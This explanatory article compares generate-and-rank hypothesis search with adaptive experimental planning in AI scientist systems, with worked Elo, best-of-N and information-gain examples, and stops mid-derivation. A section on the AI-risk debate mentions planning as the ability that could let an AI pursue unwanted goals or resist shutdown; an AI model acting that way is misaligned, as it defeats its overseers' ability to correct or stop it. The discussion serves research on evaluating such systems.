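# Generate-and-rank search and adaptive experimental planning in automated scientist systems

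## Four AI scientist systems and the question about planning

An AI scientist is a system that uses language models to carry out several stages of research, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning or running experiments, analysing data and writing up the findings. These systems differ in how they choose what to test. Some generate many hypotheses and keep the few that score best in reviews or tournaments. Others use the result of one experiment to choose the next.

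Two hypothetical laboratories, Ash and Birch, illustrate the difference. Both want a drug for the same eye disease. Ash writes down 1,000 ideas, compares them on paper and tests the best five. It settles the list before the first experiment, so no result can change it. Birch picks one idea and tests it. If the drug helps the diseased cells, the second experiment looks for the mechanism. If the drug does nothing, the second experiment checks whether it got into the cells. Either laboratory may find a working drug.

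Ash uses generate-and-rank search, which means producing many candidate hypotheses and keeping those a judge scores highest, with no new experimental results in between. A language model, a formula or a human expert can act as the judge, comparing or scoring the candidates before anyone tests them. Birch uses adaptive experimental planning, which means choosing each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. A laboratory can also mix the two, for instance by testing five ideas from a ranked list and then using the results to write a new list.

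### Agents, scaffolds and experiments

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a likely continuation. By itself, it produces a passage and stops. A language model agent is a model with tools and a loop. The model outputs a request, such as one for a literature search, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. Some recent agents need very few tools. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing agent as a language model with essentially one tool, which executes code.

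The scaffold is the ordinary program that controls when the model is called, what input it receives and what happens to its output. A short scaffold could reproduce Ash by requesting 1,000 ideas, calling the model again to compare them in pairs, sorting them and printing the top five. Another could reproduce Birch by requesting one experiment, running it and pasting the result into the next request. Both could use the same language model, so the model's abilities alone do not show which process a system follows. A choice that looks like the model's may instead come from code that a programmer wrote.

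Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) discuss two common scaffolding techniques in *The AI Scientist-v2*. In Reflexion, the model reviews and criticises its earlier answers. In tree search, the scaffold keeps many partial solutions and returns to the ones that seem worth extending. Both techniques use extra computation. Many scaffolds are also multi-agent systems, which divide the work among several agents with different instructions.

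Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while working on a request, as opposed to the computation used to train the model. Ash could use more of it by writing 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000. An automated Birch could use more by running a longer chain of experiments or by thinking longer about each one.

A wet-lab experiment uses physical material such as cells, bacteria or drugs. Biologists describe work on cells or tissue outside a living body as in vitro. A computational experiment needs only a computer, for example to train a small neural network under changed conditions or to run a new analysis of an existing dataset. Both count as experiments because the system cannot determine the outcome from the text and reasoning it already has. A debate between two language models over which drug is more likely to work is not an experiment in this sense.

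### The four systems

Google announced its AI co-scientist, whose current name is Co-Scientist, in February 2025. A user types in a research goal, and the system returns hypotheses, a research overview and experimental protocols, as Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, explain. (Coscientist, without the hyphen, is an earlier and unrelated system for chemistry.)

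FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, introduced Robin in May 2025 (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Robin takes the name of a disease and proposes an assay (a laboratory procedure for measuring an effect) and a ranked list of drugs to test in it. Scientists run the tests and upload the data, then Robin analyses the results and proposes new candidates.

Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Users supply a research objective and a dataset. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a run lasts up to 12 hours and produces three or four scientific reports, in which every statement cites either a publication or the code behind an analysis.

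Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist-v2 in April 2025 with academic collaborators, including some at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. Given a broad topic in machine learning, the system runs experiments in code and produces a complete research paper. The first version, from 2024, needed a person to write a code template for each new topic. Yamada and colleagues removed that requirement in the second version.

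None of the four does wet-lab work on its own. Human scientists tested the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and the drugs from Robin. Kosmos analyses data that someone else collected, and The AI Scientist-v2 runs only computational experiments.

By 2026 all four had developed further or contributed to later work. *Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper on 19 May 2026. The same day, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a version for individual researchers called Hypothesis Generation. Google was also previewing a version for organisations, including Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which presents a hypothesis generator that uses genetic algorithms, treats Co-Scientist as its closest multi-agent reference point.

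*Nature* published the Robin paper on the same day as Google's. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) updated their launch post, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, to report further validation in human retinal cells and a second proposed treatment mechanism, which works through the cells' circadian rhythm. White and colleagues call the *Nature* article the first paper on the principles underlying Kosmos, Robin's successor.

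Kosmos has changed the most. Edison now calls the 2025 design "legacy Kosmos". That design took a single prompt and worked alone for a long time. Its replacement is a persistent code-writing agent that converses with the user during the research, and several biopharmaceutical companies were using it by May 2026. In June, Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership that will use Kosmos in founding new biotechnology companies. In July, *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) described continuing research and engineering on Kosmos. The published technical evidence on how Kosmos chooses its analyses is about the 2025 design.

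In March 2026, *Nature* published a paper covering both the template-based and template-free versions of The AI Scientist. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists the system among the projects that led to the company's current work on self-improving AI.

The developers of three of these systems report that more test-time compute gives better output. Across 203 research goals, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, found that papers from The AI Scientist scored higher when each had a larger compute budget. Language models produced the scores in both cases, and Gottweis and Natarajan caution that Co-Scientist's rating is not based on an independent ground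 truth. Academic collaborators of Mitchener and colleagues estimated that the number of valuable findings from Kosmos grew with the number of research cycles, up to the 20 tested. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, warn that in their experience longer runs are also more likely to pursue spurious correlations. These trends don't show which process produced the improvement, since extra computation could help a system like Ash as easily as one like Birch.

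### Predicting, discovering and planning

The question of whether such systems plan comes from a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Consequentialist planning means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes, and is unrelated to the moral theory of a similar name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a traveller who goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later, and counts a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist within the narrow domain of the board. The consequentialism thesis is the claim that cognition capable of hard, novel tasks must involve such planning. If it is true, any highly capable AI scientist must be able to plan, and planning is the ability that makes it possible for an AI to pursue unwanted goals or resist shutdown. In written discussions in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and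 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about how closely capability and this kind of planning are linked. Yudkowsky expected machine learning systems with great scientific ability to have the dangerous kind of cognition as well. Ngo thought it plausible that an AI could understand the world far better than people do while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky was talking about what machine learning would produce by default and said his model of intelligence ruled out very little in principle, so the "must" in the thesis is stronger than what he defended there.

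Scientific discovery is a natural test case because, unlike prediction, it involves deciding what to investigate. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for proteins, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its builders fixed that question in advance, and users supply the sequences, so AlphaFold does not have to choose which proteins are worth knowing about. Lu and colleagues place protein-shape prediction among the specific, narrow tasks that AI could help with before large language models.

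A scientist, by contrast, seems to have to decide what to find out next. The value of an experiment lies in what its possible results would let someone conclude, so choosing one well looks like choosing an action for its predicted consequences. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, on many interpretations, doing science includes the "search for an experimental setup whose consequences distinguish between hypotheses". He also granted that an AI that only studied observations it didn't help produce would lack an important part of the problem.

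The contrast is less clear inside a working system. In some research collaborations, Google DeepMind is testing a version of Co-Scientist that can call AlphaFold as a tool. AlphaFold is still used for its one fixed question, and the protein is chosen elsewhere, perhaps by the language model, the scaffold or the human user. A scientist also does not have to decide what to find out next, though it may seem so. The staff at Ash never choose an experiment in response to a result, but they may still find a drug.

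The statement that "AI made a discovery" does not show whether the system did any planning, because the word "discovery" covers very different achievements. In one test of Co-Scientist, researchers at Imperial College London asked it to explain how one family of mobile genetic elements comes to exist in many species of bacteria. It produced the explanation that their unpublished experiments had already supported. This is evidence about the system's ability to form a hypothesis, but the experiments were over before it received the question. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues report for Kosmos likewise reproduce findings that people had made first. For the leukaemia drugs that Co-Scientist proposed, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends saying only that the system generated candidates that received in vitro support in settings where experts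 gave guidance.

Passing peer review does not settle the question either. One paper from The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the average acceptance threshold at a machine learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) describes the system as working from start to finish without human help. Lu and colleagues did not alter the text or code, but they picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. They argue that this only saved money, because the same papers would have appeared anyway among a larger number of others. Even so, a person did part of the judging. In the earlier debate, Ngo had remarked that Yudkowsky's view left room for narrow AI to write well-reviewed papers, since Yudkowsky put little trust in reviewers. Yudkowsky replied with the case of three MIT students who had already fooled scientific journals.

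Published descriptions differ on what Co-Scientist does with experimental results. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reproduces a press release that credits both Co-Scientist and Robin with interpreting results and refining hypotheses based on the findings. Mitchener and colleagues state that Google's Co-Scientist does not perform or analyse experiments, but they built a competing product and were writing about the 2025 version.

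## Generate-and-rank search: sampling hypotheses and filtering them

In a generate-and-rank search, a generator, usually a language model, writes N candidate hypotheses, a judge scores them, and the system keeps the k highest-scoring candidates. When k is 1, machine learning researchers call this best-of-N sampling. At Ash, N was 1,000 and k was 5. The judge receives no new experimental results, so its scores can depend only on the candidates' wording, the papers the system has retrieved and the judge's prior knowledge.

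A judge can score candidates one at a time or compare them in pairs. With pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to keep a consistent scale across hundreds of candidates, but the system needs a way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Google's Co-Scientist uses pairwise comparison in a tournament.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives every candidate a number and adjusts it after each match. If hypothesis A has rating a and hypothesis B has rating b, the expected score of A is

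E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

E is the predicted chance that A wins, with a draw counting as half a win. After the match, the new rating of A is

a + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The constant K sets how far a single match can move a rating.

Suppose two hypotheses both start with an Elo rating of 1200 and K is 32. Each has an expected score of 0.5. If the judge picks the first, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1216, while the second falls to 1184. If they meet again and the judge picks the second, the first loses about 17.5 points, because its higher rating had raised its expected score to 0.546. The first ends at 1198.5 and the second at 1201.5. Each has won once, but the more recent winner is ahead because Elo updates depend on the order of the matches.

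The Bradley–Terry model avoids this. It gives each candidate a positive strength p, and the chance that candidate i beats candidate j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A program fits all the matches together, finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If two candidates have played only each other and won once each, they get equal strengths, regardless of who won first. Elo's expected score uses the same formula, with strength p equal to 10^(rating/400), so a candidate with three times the strength of another is expected to win 75% of their matches and is rated about 191 Elo points higher. A candidate that has never lost has no finite best-fitting strength, so implementations usually add a small penalty on extreme values.

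Comparing every pair among 1,000 hypotheses takes 499,500 comparisons. A Swiss tournament takes only 500 per round, because it pairs each hypothesis with one other that has a similar record. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a search in which an AI agent started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament.

Neither method checks the judge. If a judge always picked the longer of two hypotheses, both would produce a very consistent ranking by length.

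### What a larger sample buys

A simple model shows how much a search gains from extra candidates. Suppose that the true quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the average. The judge's scores, measured in the same way, are also normal and have a correlation of ρ (rho) with true quality. At ρ = 1 the judge ranks perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it picks at random. The quality of any candidate is then

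quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest score therefore leaves the average noise at zero. The expected quality of the pick is

ρ × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the expected highest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns below give the expected quality of the pick for a weak judge and a better one.

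| N | E[max of N] | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |

With 30 candidates and the weak judge, the pick lies 0.61 standard deviations above average. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 raises that to 0.97, while keeping 30 candidates and doubling ρ raises it to 1.22. The weak judge would need about 25,000 candidates to match 1.22, because E[max of N] grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N).

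These are averages, and individual picks vary a lot. With 1,000 candidates and ρ = 0.3, the top-ranked candidate is worse than the average candidate about one time in six.

This is a good reason to test a shortlist instead of a single winner. If Ash tests its top five out of 1,000 at ρ = 0.3, and the tests reveal true quality, the best of the five should lie about 2.0 standard deviations above average, twice the figure for the untested winner. Testing five candidates chosen at random would still find one at about 1.16, so much of what such a search achieves can come from the final experiments.

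### How accurately judges predict results

For real judges, ρ is hard to measure because someone has to find out how good the candidates really were. Most studies report how often a judge chooses the better of two ideas. In the model above, a judge orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 60% at ρ = 0.3 and 70% at ρ = 0.6. Converting a reported accuracy to ρ this way is rough, since researchers rarely pick test pairs at random.

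*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models judge research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models are unreliable.

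Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but no other model whose effort they varied improved in both of their test formats. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. However, the filtering made the task easier than an ordinary tournament match. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question.

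TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong about what will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers a natural language processing idea to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24 using the 4,000-seed search described above. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers.

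Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas, although the final difference between the groups was not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether a method worked, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Selection may also account for part of the fall. If the same misleading features improved a proposal's tournament ranking and its scores from human reviewers, the winners' scores were inflated from the start.

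Si and colleagues also report the rank correlation between the early and later ratings. For the overall score, it was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.12 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.39. The samples are too small to rule out a true correlation of 0.3 for the overall score, but there is no evidence here that experts could tell which of these ideas would turn out well. All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and other kinds of research may be more predictable.

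Experts did no better when the question had a more objective answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts and a language model descriptions of two competing methods from a published paper and asked which had won on more benchmarks. On 45 NLP pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older literature, was right 29 times. Its accuracy was 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished projects from the Si study.

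Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing independently each time would score 25% under that rule, so the models without extra training may have performed a little better than that description suggests. The gain from training is large either way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training match or beat frontier models at this kind of forecast, but it does not show that they improve a working search for ideas.

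Giving a judge the results of earlier experiments also improves its ranking, even without extra training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of changes to how AI models train or run, each with its measured gain. A language model then predicted the gains from changes outside those records. Across five research settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains averaged 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with them. In the model above, that improvement would raise the expected quality of the top pick among 16 candidates from about 0.9 to 1.4. With a correlation of 0.51, a search would need more than ten times as many candidates to reach 1.4.

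The records improved the judge much more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, increasing the reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89. A search with such a judge still counts as generate-and-rank if all the records predate the search. But the records used by Wang and colleagues took about 172,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips to produce.

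A judge may do worse on its own proposals. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read new NLP papers, proposed five small experiments for each and ranked them. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three language models chose the most valuable one in each set based on the results. The proposing agent's first choice matched theirs 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written down first did almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Language models supplied all the labels and the study had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether a researcher would have ranked the experiments better.

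On this evidence, 0.3 is a reasonable guess at ρ for a language model without special training that judges broad research ideas. Values of 0.6 or more have appeared mainly when the judge had past results to learn from and the candidates were narrow enough to score on a benchmark. Nearly all of these studies concern AI research, so judges could be much better or worse at ranking drugs or biological mechanisms.

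### Limits of sampling

The formula for the best of N assumes that the candidates are independent, but language models tend to produce similar ones. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of r, because they share an approach or an assumption, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 the gain halves, so a search over 1,000 such candidates gains about as much as one over 12 independent candidates.

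Kanke found that 44% of the study's 415 experiments matched an entry on lists of obvious follow-ups that the same models had written after seeing only the original paper. For one paper on faster text generation, the four larger models worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts put the same experiment first. Removing duplicates reduces the judge's work but doesn't add the ideas that a more varied generator would have produced.

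The formula also assumes that the judge is as reliable about extreme scores as about ordinary ones. A search over many candidates is likely to find the cases where the judge makes its largest errors, so a larger search can give a worse result. Suppose that 1% of candidates have a flaw that makes them one standard deviation worse than the rest on average but raises the judge's score by five standard deviations. A sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no flawed candidates, and at ρ = 0.3 the expected quality of the pick is about 0.2 standard deviations above average. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten flawed candidates, one of which almost always wins, and the expected quality falls to about 0.5 standard deviations below average.

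Real proposals have features that could mislead a judge in this way. One AI idea in the study by Si and colleagues promised that native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation, and none of the human ideas did. Leaving those six out did not remove the gap, so they explain only a small part of it. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist.

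When language models judge ideas, they also make errors that have little to do with merit. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. A search that rewrote proposals to win these comparisons could therefore succeed by restating the question.

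Some judges barely distinguish good ideas from bad ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. In one of its tests, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals but only 74% of the sound ones. Pairwise comparison prevents blanket approval by forcing a judge to choose between ideas, but a judge with no preference for the better idea still won't choose it reliably.

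Even a perfect judge can only choose from the hypotheses the generator produces. If each draw has a one in a thousand chance of producing the best hypothesis, 1,000 draws will include it 63% of the time, but only about 0.1% of the time if the chance is one in a million. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested for this problem by giving six language models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. Together, the proposals covered the tasks and general methods that researchers went on to use, but they rarely included the same concrete approaches.

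In *IdeaTaste*, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea gave the lowest marks to AI proposals that shared no idea with any human paper. This suggests that the models did not find better ideas that people overlooked. But the reviews are opinions about untested proposals, with the weaknesses described above, so the models may still have found such ideas, and a mismatch with later papers doesn't prove that they missed good ones.

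### Rewriting the winners

After the first ranking, many systems ask the language model to rewrite the best candidates or combine two of them. They then enter the new versions in the tournament and repeat the process. This can look like learning from experience, because later hypotheses depend on earlier rankings.

Repeated rewriting gives the system no new evidence about the world. Let D stand for everything the system has at the start, including its training, the papers it can read and the research goal. Each new draft comes from D and the random choices involved in generating text, which have no connection to whether a drug works. A perfect reasoner who knew D would therefore give the drug the same probability of working after a hundred rounds of rewriting as before the first. A literature search between rounds can bring other people's findings to the system's attention, but it can't supply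 the result of a test that nobody has done.

Rewriting can still improve a hypothesis, because language models are far from perfect reasoners. A second draft may remove a contradiction or account for a side effect that the first left out. In mathematics, repeated drafting can produce a complete proof, since reasoning alone can settle the question. For an untested drug, repeated drafting can only bring the hypothesis closer to the best guess that existing knowledge allows.

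Repeated judging has a similar limit. Averaging over many matches reduces the random part of a judge's error but not the judge's bias, such as a preference for ambitious evaluations. A rewrite that fits this bias raises a hypothesis's rating just as a real improvement would. Rising Elo ratings over a run are therefore weak evidence that the hypotheses are getting closer to the truth.

Ash would need to run an assay to find out whether the first drug gets into the eye cells, however many times it rewrote its five top-ranked ideas.

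## Adaptive experimental planning: letting results choose the next experiment

Adaptive experimental planning uses a policy, a rule that chooses each experiment based on the previous experiments and their results. How Birch follows up its first drug test is a simple example.

Let ξ_t (xi) stand for the experiment in round t and y_t for its result. The history before round t is

h_(t−1) = (ξ_1, y_1), …, (ξ_(t−1), y_(t−1))

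and a policy π is any function that gives

ξ_t = π(h_(t−1))

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) represents a policy as a decision tree, with an experiment at each node and a branch for each possible result. A fixed batch, such as Ash's five drugs, is the special case in which every branch from a node leads to the same next experiment.

The definition allows anything to compute π, including a lookup table, a formula, a neural network or a person. It also allows poor choices. For example, a laboratory would be following an adaptive policy if it moved forward through an alphabetical list of drugs after each success and backward after each failure. To choose well, a policy needs some measure of an experiment's value.

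### Expected information gain

One such measure is how much uncertainty an experiment removes. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied a measure of this kind to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

Let θ (theta) be the unknown, for instance which of several hypotheses is true, and let p(θ) be the prior, the probabilities that a scientist gives the hypotheses before the experiment. The uncertainty in the prior is its entropy,

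H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

which comes out in bits. It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 4 bits for sixteen. After experiment ξ gives result y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, p(θ | y, ξ), and the information gain is the fall in entropy. Nobody knows y in advance, so expected information gain (EIG) averages over the possible results:

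EIG(ξ) = Σ_y p(y | ξ) × (H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y, ξ)])

Here p(y | ξ) is the probability of result y under the scientist's current beliefs. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent form, the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the scientist knew θ. An experiment is therefore informative when its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the scientist knew θ. A coin toss is hard to predict, but its expected information gain about a drug is zero because knowing the truth about the drug wouldn't make the toss easier to predict.

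Suppose that Birch's first drug did nothing, and the staff think it equally likely that the drug stayed outside the cells or that it got in and failed. An imaging test can detect the drug inside the cells and is right 90% of the time. Its expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the image shows the drug inside, the staff become 90% confident that it got in, and a second image with independent errors would have an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. The second image would have an 18% chance of contradicting the first, which would return the staff to 50% and leave them less certain than before. A single result can therefore have a negative information gain, but the average over all possible results is never negative.

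Rainforth and colleagues describe the traditional form of sequential Bayesian experimental design, which repeats four steps:

1. Start with a prior over the hypotheses and a model of how likely each result is under each hypothesis.
2. Calculate the expected information gain of every available experiment and choose the highest.
3. Run that experiment and record the result.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round.

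The formula stays the same from round to round, but the probabilities in it change with each result, so the best experiment can change too. The calculation in step 2 can be very slow because it averages over possible results and, for each result, averages again over the hypotheses. According to Rainforth and colleagues, this slowness has arguably been the largest barrier to using the method, although newer techniques have made the calculation considerably faster.

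The unknown θ can be a complete explanation, the identity of the best drug in a collection, or a prediction that someone needs later. The choice of θ matters for a laboratory like Birch because an experiment can reveal a lot about how a disease works while giving little help in choosing a drug.

*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) describes a method that looks for the experiment on which two equally well-fitting models disagree most. It did better than an entropy-based method in tests on models of signalling in human cells.

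### Sixteen hypotheses with two kinds of test

How much adapting helps depends on the available tests. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of sixteen doses, numbered 1 to 16, all equally likely. Testing a dose shows only whether it is high enough.

An adaptive laboratory tests dose 8 first. If it works, the threshold is from 1 to 8, and the next test is at dose 4. If it fails, the next test is at dose 12. Each result halves the number of possible thresholds, so four tests always find the threshold.

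A batch fixed in advance needs all 15 tests, from dose 1 to dose 15. If it left out dose 6, no other test could distinguish a threshold of 6 from a threshold of 7. A fixed batch of only four tests, spaced as evenly as possible, would provide about 2.3 of the 4 bits needed and leave three or four candidate thresholds. The difference grows with the number of doses. For 1,024 doses, an adaptive laboratory needs 10 tests and a fixed batch needs 1,023.

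A program can find this strategy greedily, by maximising expected information gain one test at a time without planning later rounds. A test at dose 8 has an expected gain of 1 bit because both results are equally likely. A test at dose 1 would probably fail, so its expected gain is only 0.34 bits. The program will therefore keep halving the range.

The fixed batch has the advantage that all its tests can run at once. If each test takes a week, the adaptive laboratory needs four weeks and the batch needs one. A laboratory could compromise by testing doses 4, 8 and 12 together, which leaves four candidates, and then running three more tests at once to separate them. That takes six tests and two weeks.

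Now suppose that exactly one of sixteen blood samples contains a virus, again with equal probabilities. A technician can mix drops from any group of samples and test the mixture. The technician numbers the samples from 0 to 15 and writes each number as four binary digits, so sample 5 becomes 0101. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the four results are negative, positive, negative and positive, the virus is in sample 5.

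The technician can prepare all four mixtures before seeing any results. An adaptive scheme can't guarantee an answer with fewer mixtures, since three positive-or-negative results can form only eight patterns. It can't use fewer on average either if every possible answer is equally likely, and it would take four rounds of testing instead of one.

Both problems start with sixteen equally likely hypotheses (4 bits of uncertainty) and use tests with two possible results. They differ only in which tests are available. A mixture can split the hypotheses in any way, while a dose test can split them only at one point in a fixed order, so the most useful place to split depends on earlier results.

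Adapting would also be useful for the blood samples if some were more likely than others to contain the virus. If one sample had a 50% chance of containing it, the technician could test that sample alone first, and half the time would need no other test.

### When greedy choice fails

A microbiologist wants to know whether two patients carry the same strain of a bacterium. The bacterium has two equally common strains, and the patients caught theirs independently. If bits A and B record the patients' strains, the answer is A XOR B, which is 1 when the strains differ and 0 when they match.

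Sequencing the bacteria from one patient gives 0 bits of information about whether the two patients carry the same strain, because the other patient still has a 50% chance of carrying it. Sequencing both gives 1 bit, which settles the question. The microbiologist can also compare the patients' symptoms, which gives the right answer 60% of the time and so provides about 0.03 bits.

A greedy program allowed two tests calculates that sequencing one patient would provide 0 bits of information and checking symptoms would provide 0.03, so it checks symptoms. Sequencing one patient would still provide 0 bits after that, so the program next chooses another equally weak test if one is available, for a total of about 0.06 bits. With an endless supply of independent weak tests, it would never choose sequencing and would need about 59 tests on average to reach 99% confidence in the answer.

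A program with two-step lookahead would find the right pair of tests by comparing how much each pair could reveal. It would choose to sequence both patients, which gives a full bit of information.

Lookahead and adaptation are separate requirements. Comparing the strains requires lookahead, but the microbiologist should sequence the second patient whatever the first result is, so the two tests can be a fixed batch. Searching for a dose requires adaptation but no lookahead.

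Rainforth and colleagues explain that greedy design is suboptimal in general, because an experiment also affects how much later experiments can reveal. The best policy maximises the expected information gain summed over all rounds. In the strain example, this sum is 0 + 1 when the microbiologist sequences both patients and about 0.03 + 0.03 when the program chooses greedily.

Checking every possible future to find the best policy soon takes too much computation. One alternative is deep adaptive design, which trains a neural network on simulated series of experiments. The network takes the history as input and outputs the next experiment, and training adjusts it to increase the total information gained over the series. During the real experiment, the network makes each choice in a single quick calculation. It doesn't simulate any futures at that point, but its choices can still take later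 rounds into account because it was trained on whole series. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have chosen better experiments than traditional greedy methods.

### Adaptive submodularity

Greedy choice works well when experiments have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause made this idea precise for adaptive policies. Let f measure the value of a set of experiments and their results, and let ψ (psi) be what the scientist has observed so far. They write

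Δ(e | ψ)

for the expected increase in f from doing experiment e next. The function f is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more. In other words, no experiment ever becomes more valuable because of what other experiments have revealed. The function is also adaptive monotone if Δ(e | ψ) is never negative, so that no experiment is expected to do harm.

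If both conditions hold, a greedy policy with k experiments achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the expected value of the best possible policy with k experiments, even if that policy uses unlimited lookahead. Lookahead can therefore raise the expected value by at most about 58% over greedy choice.

The proof bounds the gap between the greedy policy's value so far and the best policy's value. If the scientist ran the whole best policy next, its k experiments would close the gap. With diminishing returns, none of those experiments can be expected to add more than the best single experiment available now. The greedy policy chooses that experiment, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap on average. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

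Extra experiments can compensate for a greedy policy's lack of lookahead. A greedy policy that runs 2k experiments achieves at least 86% of the value of the best policy that runs k, and one that runs 3k achieves at least 95%. Golovin and Krause also show that if each choice is only guaranteed to be half as good as the best available, a greedy policy that runs k experiments still achieves at least 39%.

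The conditions hold for an important class of problems, in which experiments have no noise and each result rules out some hypotheses. Let f be the total prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out so far. Suppose that the surviving hypotheses that predict a positive result have total probability a, and those that predict a negative result have total probability b. The experiment is then expected to rule out

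2ab / (a + b)

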